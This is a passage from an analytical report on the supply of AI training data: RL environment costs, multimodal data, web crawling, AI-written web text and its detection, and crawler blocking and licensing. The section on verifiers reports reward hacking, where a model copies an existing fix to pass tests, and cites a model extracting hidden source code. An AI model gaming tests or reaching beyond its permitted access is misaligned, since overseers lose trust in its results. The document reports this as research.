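| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is far less than the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give for OpenAI's projected research compute in 2026.

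Training a model on a task can cost more than making the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 each time a developer trains on the task, or $2,400 for five uses. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in arguing that buyers should pay for better ones. A developer's own cost may be lower than $15 per million tokens.

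A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Under Mechanize's assumptions, one training run on all of them would produce 16 trillion tokens of attempts, slightly more than the text used to train Llama 3. But the verifier would return only 32 million verdicts, which hold at most 4 megabytes of information. The quality of the verdicts matters so much because the model would write nearly all the new text itself.

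Interviewees said the hardest part of producing more tasks was keeping quality high, so money is probably not the main limit on supply. Suppliers can find experts but struggle to manage them and to make sure they don't hand the work to a language model.

### When the verifier is wrong

A model under training will exploit any weakness in its verifier, a problem known as reward hacking. In the booking example, the project's files might include a later version of the program with the fault already fixed. A model that copies the fix passes every test, and training then teaches it to look for such shortcuts. Interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of an environment, and one said that achieving it takes many rounds of correction. Frontier models still have this problem. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code.

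Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports the same concern from Ross Taylor, a former research lead at Meta. It also quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and an investor in an environment company, who was optimistic about environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning. If he is right, labs may still use the environments after another training method replaces reinforcement learning.

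Many kinds of work have no clear test. Even in programming, several solutions may pass the same tests while only one is easy to maintain. Developers then have to rely on less certain methods, such as having a language model grade answers against a list of criteria.

Skills that models learn on one kind of problem may transfer only to similar problems. One company founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less. Sun and colleagues tested transfer with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models that had learned to handle a rotating ball and a rotating box separately made solid gains when both rotated at once. They did much worse on cases that needed a different kind of insight, such as a starting position that makes the motion repeat exactly.

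Ord therefore expects gains from reinforcement learning to be deep but narrow. He points out that DeepMind's superhuman Go agent could not play noughts and crosses against a child. Language models start with much broader knowledge, so they should transfer skills better than that agent did, but current experiments do not show how much better.

### Learning from the world

Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems should eventually get most of their data from their own experience. They think that human text in mathematics, programming and science is approaching its limits, and that it cannot contain discoveries people have not made. They propose agents that act over months or years and learn from measured results. For instance, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from a person's opinion of its advice.

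Such agents could collect facts that rewriting and self-play cannot supply, like a rain gauge reading. Measurements would also help in fields where a program cannot check a written answer.

Checking answers with laboratory experiments is slow. Training on 1,000 laboratory problems with 64 attempts at each would take 64,000 experiments. If each experiment lasts a week and the laboratory can run 100 at once, one pass through the problems takes more than 12 years. Most software tests finish within minutes, and a developer can run as many in parallel as its computers allow. Verified data will therefore probably grow much faster in mathematics and software, including the software side of AI research, than in medicine or biology. Simulations could shorten the wait, but researchers would still need real experiments to find out where the simulations are wrong.

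## How much can images, audio and video add?

By Epoch AI's central estimates, images, audio and video would roughly double the raw supply of training data. They would do much less to relieve the shortage of text, because models trained on both images and text predict text about as well as models trained on text alone. Training on images does improve some kinds of spatial reasoning, and video looks useful for robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

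### How pictures and sound become tokens

A square colour image 256 pixels wide consists of 196,608 numbers, too many for a model to treat each as a token, so an encoder condenses the image first. The encoder used in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) turns such an image into a grid of 32 by 32 cells and matches each cell to one of 8,192 entries in a learned list. The image becomes 1,024 tokens, which a model can predict one after another, like words.

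Other models cut the image into patches and convert the numbers in each patch directly into the form they use internally for a word, without using the list. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 256 tokens. Larger patches give fewer tokens but preserve less fine detail, such as small print.

For speech, Aghajanyan and colleagues used an encoder that turns each second of audio into 50 units, each chosen from a set of 2,000 sound units. Models usually process video as a series of still images. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues took one frame per second and encoded each separately, so their model would get little information about a ball that bounces twice between frames.

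The number of tokens in a picture depends on the encoder as well as the picture. Epoch AI compares Chameleon-34B, which uses 1,024 tokens per image, with an efficient encoder that needs only 32. Those 32 tokens come from a smaller vocabulary than a language model's, so each holds less information. Epoch AI counts them as equal to about 22 text tokens.

### Epoch AI's estimate

The estimate dates from the 2024 feasibility study. People take about a trillion photographs a year, from which Epoch AI infers a stock of around 10 trillion images. YouTube has about 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds each, or 8.6 trillion seconds in all, which Epoch AI rounds up to 10 trillion seconds for the whole internet. At 22 tokens for each image and each second of video, the total is 440 trillion tokens.

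Audio adds less. Epoch AI estimates that there are 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public recordings that do not duplicate other data, or 50–100 trillion tokens at somewhat under 100 tokens per second.

Images, audio and video together amount to about as much data as the indexed web's 500 trillion tokens of text. Epoch AI says they could plausibly triple the data supply and allow training runs ten times as large, but its central estimates imply only a doubling. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, twice the data supports a training run with about four times as much compute.

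The image count is also generous because it covers the photographs people take, most of which presumably stay on phones and in private accounts.

The choice of encoder makes an even bigger difference.

| Tokens per image or second of video | Where the figure comes from | Total for 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Epoch AI's low estimate | 40 trillion tokens |
| 22 | Epoch AI's central estimate | 440 trillion |
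| 290 | Epoch AI's high estimate | 5,800 trillion |
| 1,024 | Chameleon-34B | 20,500 trillion |

All four rows describe the same pictures and videos. A developer who switches to a more detailed encoder gets more tokens to train on, but no new scenes or events.

Epoch AI's overall range, which includes text, is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens (a quadrillion is 1,000 trillion). To show how the total could reach the top of that range, Epoch AI starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and a combined 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion tokens. If the stock doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80%, and the model makes ten passes over the rest, the result is 24 quadrillion, which Epoch AI rounds to 20. This calculation counts all ten passes in full, although under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues they are worth fewer than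 eight passes over fresh text.

At the low end of the range, all the data together would be worth less than the raw text of the indexed web. The high end would allow a training run more than 3,000 times as large as the low end would. The number of tokens assigned to each image is the least certain input. Epoch AI's high estimate is 145 times its low one, compared with a 16-fold range for the amount of text on the indexed web.

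Even if images, audio and video doubled the supply of training data, the extra data would last only about ten months if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, or about four years if compute grows only 1.4-fold a year.

### Transcripts

Speech can also add directly to the supply of text, because programs such as OpenAI's Whisper can transcribe recordings. Epoch AI assumes that speech yields about three text tokens per second. As an example, it estimates that 30 million ten-minute podcasts would yield 2.7 billion tokens, but its inputs multiply to 54 billion.

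The same rate gives a rough limit on the total. The 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio that Epoch AI estimates would yield 1.5–3 trillion tokens. YouTube's videos would yield another 26 trillion if somebody spoke during every second of them. The real figure must be much lower, since many videos contain music, silence or speech that already exists in writing.

Transcripts could add at most about 30 trillion tokens, which is 6% of the indexed web but nearly as much as DeepSeek's whole dataset for V4. Developers keep only about a fifth of web text, so if most of the speech were usable, transcripts would increase the usable supply by up to 30%. A 30% increase would delay the shortage by three or four months if training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, or by about a year and a half if they grow 18% a year. These figures ignore any limits that rights holders place on using the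 recordings.

Adding transcripts to the audio tokens in Epoch AI's total would count the same words twice. A transcript is the better choice for a developer who mainly wants the words, because three text tokens take far less compute than the 50 to 100 audio tokens for the same second of speech. Audio is worth the extra compute for tone of voice, accents and sounds that are not speech.

### Do pictures make a model better at language?

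Epoch AI counts visual tokens in its total as if they could replace text. That would be reasonable if learning from images improved a model's language ability, but a model has a limited number of parameters, and learning about images could leave fewer for language.

Aghajanyan and colleagues tried to measure both effects. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and molecules, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds, they fitted this formula:

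L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^a + B/D^b

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of separate models, each trained on one kind of data. C is the benefit from what the two kinds have in common. The last two terms are the harm from competition between them, which shrinks as the numbers of parameters (N) and tokens (D) grow. Since C stays constant, a large enough model should gain from the mixture.

For speech and text, the formula predicted a crossover at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it outperformed separate speech and text models. That run took only about 10²² FLOP, so today's frontier models should be far beyond the crossover. But the formula predicts the average loss on both kinds of data, which can fall even if the model improves only on speech.

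*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) reports on 457 models, most of them trained on text and images together from the start. Loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as in GPT-3, so a developer can plan a large multimodal run much as it would plan a text run. Models that took in image patches directly did as well as models with a separate vision encoder. But the study compared designs and does not show whether training on images made the models better at language.

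That question is hard to answer by adding images, because the images usually come with captions, which are extra text. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) finds a related problem in several earlier studies, which mixed plain text into their image data and so changed both the proportions and the total amount of data at once.

In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by removing only the pictures. They trained six pairs of models, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of images with their accompanying text. In each pair, one model was trained with the images and the other with blank padding in their place. For an illustrated web page about folding a paper boat, for example, both models would get the instructions, but only one would get the photographs.

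The photographs helped the models predict the words around them. Removing them raised the loss on those words by about 3% at the smallest compute budget and 8% at the largest. On plain text, the two versions never differed by more than 0.13%, and the average difference was close to zero. Their average scores on 15 language tests were also nearly the same.

In this experiment, pictures did not replace any plain text. But the 3-billion-parameter models had more than 80 tokens of plain text per parameter, so pictures might help more when text is scarce. The models also only had to predict words, not pictures.

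Tong and colleagues trained models to predict pictures. They compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models that received the same text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video slightly improved predictions of web text, while adding captioned images made them slightly worse. When tested on Meta's internal notes, every model trained on a mixture did slightly worse than the text-only model. The team attributes the worse results to the captions, which are worded differently from ordinary web pages, and concludes that a model can learn from video without losing its language skills.

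This helps a developer who wants a model that can see, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of text. Doubling the amount of text would have cut the data penalty by about 18% under the Chinchilla formula, whereas doubling the total data by adding video and pictures barely changed the loss on text.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, found the same imbalance. Text seems to improve a model's visual skills more than visual data improves its language skills. With text fixed at 50 billion tokens, adding up to 200 billion tokens of images and captions slightly lowered language scores. When the researchers instead fixed the amount of visual data and added text, every visual skill they tested improved.

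These models were all much smaller than frontier models, and pictures helped them more with the surrounding text as compute grew. A larger model might also transfer more from pictures to plain text, but results on plain text were flat up to 3 billion active parameters, so there is little reason to expect it.

### Spatial reasoning

Training on images did improve one kind of text-only reasoning. Wu and colleagues gave their models written problems about where things are, with no images. The largest model trained with images scored 44.25%, while its counterpart trained without them scored 39.87%.

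Training with pictures helped most clearly with finding objects, following routes and planning moves. In one test, the model reads a description of some blocks and must list the moves that build a given tower, and a single illegal move counts as failure. The model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of these problems, compared with 21.0% for its counterpart trained without them. On geometry, spatial relations and physical common sense, pictures made little difference on average over the course of training.

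The advantage did not grow steadily with model size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million active parameters, only about 1.2 points at 590 million and 874 million, and 4.4 points at 3 billion. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the training runs to see how much of this variation was chance. Training on more tokens helped much more than adding pictures. Without pictures, the largest model's score rose from 20.8% to 39.9% as training increased from 25 billion to 325 billion tokens.

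### Video and the physical world

A model might learn things from video that people rarely write down. Few writers explain that a cup slides when someone tilts a tray, because readers already know it, but a video shows how far the tray tilts before the cup moves. Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality" and regard unlabelled video as a large, mostly unused resource.

Video generators offer some evidence that this knowledge can be learned. In 2025, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that the company's Veo 3 could solve simple mazes and other visual puzzles it was not designed for. However, a generator can solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail the same puzzle on the next. The tests also do not show whether this skill would improve a language model's answers.

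Tong and colleagues tested a more practical use by training a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. The model takes four frames from a robot's camera and a written movement command, and predicts the next view. To plan a route, a program uses the model to simulate 120 sequences of movements and picks those whose final view is closest to a picture of the goal.

General video was more useful than additional robot recordings. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of general video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In another experiment with 200 billion tokens, a mixture with only 1% navigation data gave competitive results, and larger shares of navigation data brought little further gain.

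This is encouraging because robot recordings are scarce. Ordinary video shows what happened but seldom what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The small amount of navigation data seems to have been enough to connect actions with their results. But navigation is probably an easy case, since a robot can judge its position mostly by sight, while tightening a screw also requires it to judge forces that cameras don't record.

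### LeCun's objection

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of Tong's co-authors, has long argued that predicting every pixel is the wrong way to learn from video. When a camera turns slowly in a café, for example, a model can reasonably predict that more tables will appear, but not the pattern on each tablecloth. If it has to predict every pixel, it uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details. A simple model may also average all the possible tablecloths into a blur. Modern video generators largely avoid the blur by producing one plausible scene, but they still have to produce all the detail.

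LeCun proposes predicting abstract representations instead. One network summarises the video so far, another summarises what comes next, and the model learns to predict the second summary from the first. The second summary can omit details such as tablecloths while still including the tables. Training must stop the networks from giving every scene the same summary, which would make prediction easy but useless.

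Some of Tong and colleagues' results support LeCun's proposal. Their models generated better images and answered more questions correctly with representations from SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to match pictures with text, than with representations designed mainly to reconstruct the picture. Models trained on raw pixels generated worse images, but came fairly close on questions and were the best at predicting text. This was only a partial test of his proposal, because the encoder was fixed in advance and the models still had to produce complete images.

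LeCun's approach has not removed the need for specialised data. Tong and colleagues note that planning systems built on pretrained visual representations, including Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's design, still need recordings of the specific task. If LeCun is right, most of the world's video may be valuable, but only with training methods different from those that work for text.

### What the extra data costs

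A visual token takes as much compute to train on as a text token. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated that adding 0.3 tokens of images and accompanying text for every token of plain text meant a model needed about 17% more compute in total to reach the same loss on plain text. Their paper, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, is an earlier one from the team behind the blank-padding experiment.

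That is less than we would expect from the 30% of extra tokens, so the added data helped a little with language. The help probably came from the accompanying text, because replacing the pictures with padding in the later experiment, which used the same proportions, did not change the results on plain text.

A 17% increase in compute takes less than two months if compute grows 3.55-fold a year, and between five and six months if it grows 1.4-fold a year. If half of all tokens were visual and did nothing for language, reaching the same language ability would take twice as much compute, which is about two years of growth at the slower rate.

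Tong and colleagues found that as conventional models get larger, the best amount of visual data grows faster than the best amount of text. The ideal ratio of visual data to text is 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion, and 51 times as high for one with 1 trillion. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, and the difference in growth is smaller for sparse models. Still, they suggest that a developer with plenty of video could easily devote a large part of its compute to vision.

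Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters once on 10 trillion seconds of video would take about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if each second is converted into 22 tokens. At 256 tokens per second of video, it would take 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, almost a third of the largest run that Nesov projects for 2028. An encoder with 400 million parameters would need only about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to convert the video into tokens, processing one frame for every second.

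Developers probably cannot cut costs by adding images only at the end of training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that models learned more when they were trained on images from the start. Models given images late relied too heavily on what they had already learned from text.

Storage is harder than for text, but manageable for the largest companies. One uncompressed frame 224 pixels wide takes about 150 kilobytes, so storing a frame for each of the 10 trillion seconds would take 1.5 exabytes. That is 750 times the roughly 2 petabytes needed for the text of the whole indexed web. Compression reduces the gap. A developer could also store only the encoded tokens, but would then have to collect or reload the originals whenever a better encoder appeared.

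Much of the video would not be worth keeping. An hour-long lecture filmed by a fixed camera and sampled once a second yields 3,600 nearly identical frames. For their much smaller collections, Aghajanyan and colleagues removed pornographic and watermarked images, and cut music and sensitive speech from their audio. Tong and colleagues found that captioned images from the web worked better for teaching a model to understand pictures, while professional stock photographs worked better for teaching it to make them.

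## How much new data can automated web collection bring in?

Better crawling could give a developer who relies on public archives up to about four times as much raw web text, but only once. After that, the supply would grow by perhaps 7% a year, much more slowly than the demand for training data. AI also writes a growing share of new pages, so a smaller share of the text in later crawls will be human-written.

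### From a web address to training text

A crawler starts with a list of web addresses. It downloads each page, adds any new links to the list, and uses a rule to choose what to fetch next. The Common Crawl Foundation publishes the largest open collection, with 2–3 billion addresses in each roughly monthly crawl, as Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) report in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers.

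Most of the data a crawler downloads is never used to train a model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents each step the company Hugging Face took to build FineWeb, an open English dataset, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

Suppose the crawler has downloaded a page with a recipe for lentil soup. An extraction program first separates the recipe from the menus, code and cookie notice. Filters then check the page's address against a list of adult sites, estimate whether the text is English, and look for signs of poor quality such as heavy repetition. Next, a program looks for copies of the recipe on other pages and keeps only one. The last filters remove pages where few lines end in punctuation, or where many lines are very short or repeated, such as a list of advertising keywords. They might also remove a badly formatted recipe.

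To find copies, the program computes 112 numerical fingerprints from each page's five-word sequences and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as copies if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If s is the share of five-word sequences that the pages have in common, the chance of a match is:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This comes to about 5% for pages that share half their sequences, 77% for pages that share three quarters, and over 99% for pages that share 90%.

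| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction, then address, language and basic quality filters | 36 trillion |
| Removal of copies within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further quality filters (FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Selection of educational pages (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

Epoch AI estimates that FineWeb's filtering discarded about 85% of the tokens, which implies that there were around 100 trillion to start with. Most of the loss would then have come in the first step, which removed non-English pages as well as low-quality ones. A developer who wants a multilingual model could keep more of the data.

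For the last step, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings. Training a test model on the selected pages rather than on FineWeb as a whole raised its score from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. But the classifier removed more than nine-tenths of the text. Such strict selection suits a small model, but a frontier developer who is short of text needs to keep more.

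### Why repeated crawls bring back old text

Penedo and colleagues first tried removing copies across all 96 snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. The 20 trillion tokens therefore contain about five copies of each text on average, so a model that trains on them once is in effect repeating much of its data. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that around four passes over the same data do little harm, but some pages probably appear in dozens of snapshots.

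Surprisingly, the smaller collection produced worse models. In a snapshot from 2013, the team found that the text the program had kept was worse than the text it had removed as copies, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and turn up in many crawls, while much of what appears only once is junk.

Paris and colleagues describe repeated crawling with a simple model. Each crawl collects a share c of the available pages. A share α of all pages survives until the next crawl, and new pages replace the rest. In the long run, the share of each crawl that no earlier crawl had collected is:

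(1 − α) / (1 − α(1 − c))

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that crawls of German university sites captured 46% of the available pages, and that 73% of pages survived from one year to the next. At those rates, about 45% of the pages in each yearly crawl would be new. A crawler that fetched everything would download 2.2 times as many pages, but only 27% of them would be new. It would find only about a third more new pages a year, because the less thorough crawler eventually reaches many of the pages it missed at first.

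The real web is less uniform than the formula assumes. Paris and colleagues could fit the formula to Common Crawl's records only by adding a permanent core of about 40% of web domains, which every crawl revisits. New addresses can also carry old text, so the formula probably overstates how much new text a crawl brings in.

### Pages that crawlers have missed

The largest possible gain comes from pages that public archives lack. Common Crawl holds roughly 130 trillion of the estimated 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web. If a developer collected the remaining 380 trillion and could use a fifth of them, it would gain about 76 trillion tokens, almost twice the largest dataset any developer has disclosed.

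A fourfold increase would last about a year and a half if training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, or about eight years if compute grows only 1.4-fold a year. But the projection that text will run short around 2028 already assumes that developers can use the whole indexed web. Better crawling would help them collect more of that text, but would not postpone the projected shortage. The largest companies' own crawlers may also have collected much of this text already.

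Some of the missing pages are easy to find because Common Crawl already has their addresses. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) estimates that one crawl in early 2024 left 58 million good pages unfetched, many of them at news publishers and scholarly repositories. At 1,000 tokens a page, that is 58 billion tokens. The estimate assumes that the unfetched pages on each site are as good as the ones Common Crawl fetched.

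The same shortfall in each of more than 100 crawls would total about 6 trillion tokens, though Ostendorff stresses that this figure ignores duplicates. If the missed pages overlap as much as FineWeb's snapshots do, only a little over 1 trillion tokens would remain after deduplication.

Other text is hard to extract even when the crawler has the right address. Many sites use scripts to load their text after the page opens, and Common Crawl does not run those scripts. In samples that He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) collected for *DeGenTWeb*, 32% of Common Crawl's pages had at least 200 tokens of English text, compared with 50% of pages from search results, most of which they loaded in a full browser. Search engines favour pages with plenty of text, so scripts explain only part of the gap.

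Scanned documents need another step because they are stored as pictures, and a program must first recognise the letters. The estimates of the indexed web start from ordinary page text, so they probably leave out most scanned documents.

### New pages and growing demand

Epoch AI projects that the indexed web will grow by 50% between 2024 and 2030, or about 7% a year.

| | Growth per year | Growth from 2024 to 2030 |
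|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 7% | 1.5-fold |
| Training demand if compute grows 1.4-fold a year | 18% | 2.7-fold |
| Training demand at the historical rate | 2.4-fold | about 190-fold |

Seven percent of the indexed web is about 35 trillion tokens a year, of which perhaps 7 trillion would remain after filtering. A training run of the size Nesov projects for 2028 would need around 410 trillion.

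A developer's archive can grow faster than the web if it keeps pages that have since disappeared. If 2% to 16% of links stop working each year, as Villalobos and colleagues report, and the web still grows by 7%, people must add new pages equal to 9% to 23% of the existing web each year. At the top of that range, an archive that kept everything would become about four times as large in ten years, while demand growing by 18% a year would become about five times as large.

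If compute growth slows sharply, new pages could cover a good part of the growth in demand for training data. This estimate is optimistic because it counts old text at a new address as new and ignores the rising share of AI-written pages. If demand keeps growing at its historical rate, new pages would make almost no difference.

### What autonomy adds

Common Crawl prioritizes sites that are central to the web's network of links, but centrality is a poor guide to how useful a page is for training. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) instead used a small classifier to score each page's training value and followed links from the highest-scoring pages first. This works because useful pages tend to link to other useful pages.

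Researchers tested the idea by simulating crawls through a stored copy of 900 million English web pages. For each method, they trained a model with 411 million parameters on 20 million pages and compared its score with that of a model trained on pages from the best tenth of the copy.

| What the crawler fetched first | Pages collected | Score relative to the best-tenth model |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with the most incoming links | 20 million | 69.5% |
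| Pages with the most incoming links | 40 million, best half kept | 83.3% |
| Random pages | 40 million, best half kept | 87.7% |
| Pages with the highest training value | 20 million | 95.3% |

Yu and colleagues estimate that a crawler guided by links would have to collect 96 million pages to match the result in the last row, so theirs needed 21% as many. But their crawler had to download every page before scoring it. When they count all the pages it visited, the figure rises to 48%, so their crawler saved about half the downloads.

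Ostendorff proposes scoring fewer pages. About half of the variation in quality scores is between sites, so a crawler can sample three pages from each site and then download more from the sites that score best. In simulations with a small budget, this found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per download as crawling every site to the same depth. The advantage fell to 1.7 times with larger budgets because the crawler also had to use weaker sites.

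Both methods are less useful to a developer who wants nearly all the usable text on the web, because ranking pages then mostly changes the order in which the crawler collects them. The classifiers also score sites oddly. One trained on English text gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites a median of 0.0005, so a crawler that relied on it could miss good English pages altogether.

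Besides ranking links, an AI agent could look for data that a model lacks. If tests showed that a model knew little about repairing irrigation pumps, the agent could search for manuals, fill in the search form on a manufacturer's site, read the results and search again for whatever was still missing. FineWeb-Edu demonstrates one part of this process, since it used a language model's ratings to decide which pages to keep. The crawling simulations suggest that such ratings can also guide the search. But neither simulation included an agent that identifies a gap and assembles a dataset to fill it, so on this evidence the complete process is still a proposal with no measured gain.

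Developers would probably have enough compute for automated web collection. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to read a token, so reading the indexed web's 500 trillion tokens once would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 0.2% of the compute for the training run that Nesov projects for 2028. Repeated searches and long notes would take more compute. The harder limit is that an agent can collect only what someone has already published.

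### How much of the web AI now writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurement of AI text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If it kept rising at that rate, it would pass 50% around the end of 2029.

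The share of pages containing AI text is probably much higher among new pages, because older human-written pages hold down the average. If 27% of pages turn over each year, as on the German university sites, about half of new pages must contain AI text to raise the overall share by 8 points. This estimate is rough because other sites may change faster and owners also revise existing pages. In a Graphite analysis cited by Visokay and colleagues, the share among new English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. If the share among new pages has levelled off, the overall share will eventually level off too.

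| Type of page | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

A developer can therefore find cleaner text on university and government sites, but most web pages are on less central sites. In the study, the two least central of six groups of sites held about 70% of pages and accounted for almost 80% of the increase in AI text.

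He, Ardi and colleagues found that sites consisting mostly of machine-written prose made up 20.9% of those they classified from Common Crawl's archives for January to July 2026, compared with 2.0% in late 2022. This measures something different from the 24% from Visokay and colleagues. He, Ardi and colleagues leave out sites where people wrote the text and used AI to polish it, and they classified only English sites with at least 15 suitable pages.

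### How well detectors work

AI-text detectors make many mistakes on single pages. One detector, Binoculars, looks for text that language models find unusually predictable. Famous human writing can also be predictable because models have memorised it, and a system that used Binoculars wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible. On one benchmark, Binoculars missed 20% of AI texts when it was allowed to flag 5% of human texts by mistake, and 27% when the limit was 1%.

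Combining the results from 15 pages made the classification of whole sites much more reliable. In tests, the system wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. But it misses text from the newest models, so He and colleagues treat their 20.9% as a lower bound. A commercial detector could identify those sites, but it would cost more than 300 times as much.

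Visokay and colleagues correct their estimates for such errors. In its simplest form, the correction is:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Here q is the share of pages that the detector flags, f is the share of human pages it wrongly flags, t is the share of AI pages it catches, and p is the true share of pages written by AI. If a detector catches 80% of AI pages, wrongly flags 2% of human pages and flags 21% of all pages, the true share is about 24%. The team estimated f partly from pages that Common Crawl collected before 2022, when AI text was rare. Estimates for other languages are less certain, since Binoculars caught only 15% of AI text in a multilingual test.

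This correction works for an average, but a developer who filters training data must decide whether to keep each page. Suppose half of a new batch is AI text, and the detector misses 20% of it while removing 5% of the human text. About 17% of the remaining pages would be AI text. Ordinary quality filters do not remove all of it either, because the pages that He and colleagues classified had already passed a filter for training data.

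If AI writes half of the 7 trillion usable tokens that the web gains each year, people write only about 3.5 trillion. The AI-written half has some value, since rewritten text can help a model learn, but a developer can produce such text itself from sources it trusts instead of collecting unchecked pages from unknown models. Later crawls will therefore be most useful for facts about recent events, and less useful for increasing the amount of training data.

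### What collection costs

Downloading the web is cheap for a large company. Villalobos and colleagues say that a full web page is 10 to 20 times the size of its plain text, so the 250 billion pages on the indexed web would come to about 18–35 petabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could carry that in 16 to 32 days. Running the scripts on dynamic pages would add to the processing cost.

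Filtering also takes little compute compared with training. Classifying all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on an H100 chip, and training models to test the filters took about 80,000. Those are 0.02% and 0.3% of the roughly 28 million chip-hours that Meta used in its 72-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B.

Website owners pay to serve each page that a crawler downloads. A site with 100,000 pages of typical size sends out 7–14 gigabytes every time a crawler copies it. If 20 companies each copied the site every month, it would have to answer 2 million extra requests a month, which could far exceed its human traffic. Yu and colleagues present selective crawling partly as a way to reduce this burden.

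Crawlers limit how quickly they request pages from a site to avoid overloading it. At one page per second, copying an archive of 10 million pages takes 116 days, no matter how many computers the developer owns. Ostendorff's simulations leave out this limit, even though his method concentrates downloads on the best sites. Those sites would receive more of the crawler traffic, so their owners would have more reason to block it.

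## How far do blocking, copyright and licence fees limit collection?

Blocking and copyright have so far limited developers' access to new, high-quality text more than they have reduced the total amount developers can collect. Licence fees could become a much tighter limit if US courts decide that developers must pay to train on copyrighted work. The courts have not settled this, and their decision could change what developers pay for a book more than a hundredfold.

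### Requests and barriers

Most websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may copy. A newspaper might use it to let Googlebot, Google's search crawler, visit every page but tell GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away. The file cannot stop a crawler, because the crawler's operator decides whether to obey it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) describes the system as widely respected by search engines but not legally enforceable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites legal research suggesting that ignoring the file may still have legal consequences.

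Network-level blocking is a real barrier. The site's server, or a company that carries its traffic, checks each request and withholds the page if it detects a crawler. It can recognise a crawler by its declared name, network address or behaviour, such as opening hundreds of pages a minute. An operator can sometimes get a crawler through by deliberately disguising it as an ordinary browser.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, made this kind of blocking much more common. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service. It also began testing a system that charges crawlers by the page. When a crawler requests a page, it receives a price, which its operator can pay or decline.

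A group of publishers and web companies launched Really Simple Licensing in the same year. It lets a site put machine-readable fees and conditions in its robots.txt file. But the site cannot make a crawler pay without a barrier such as Cloudflare's. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes another licensing protocol, reports that most sites still rely on robots.txt and that newer files such as ai.txt also lack an enforcement mechanism.

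Site owners used to accept crawling because search engines sent them readers. In March 2025, Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults. The participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

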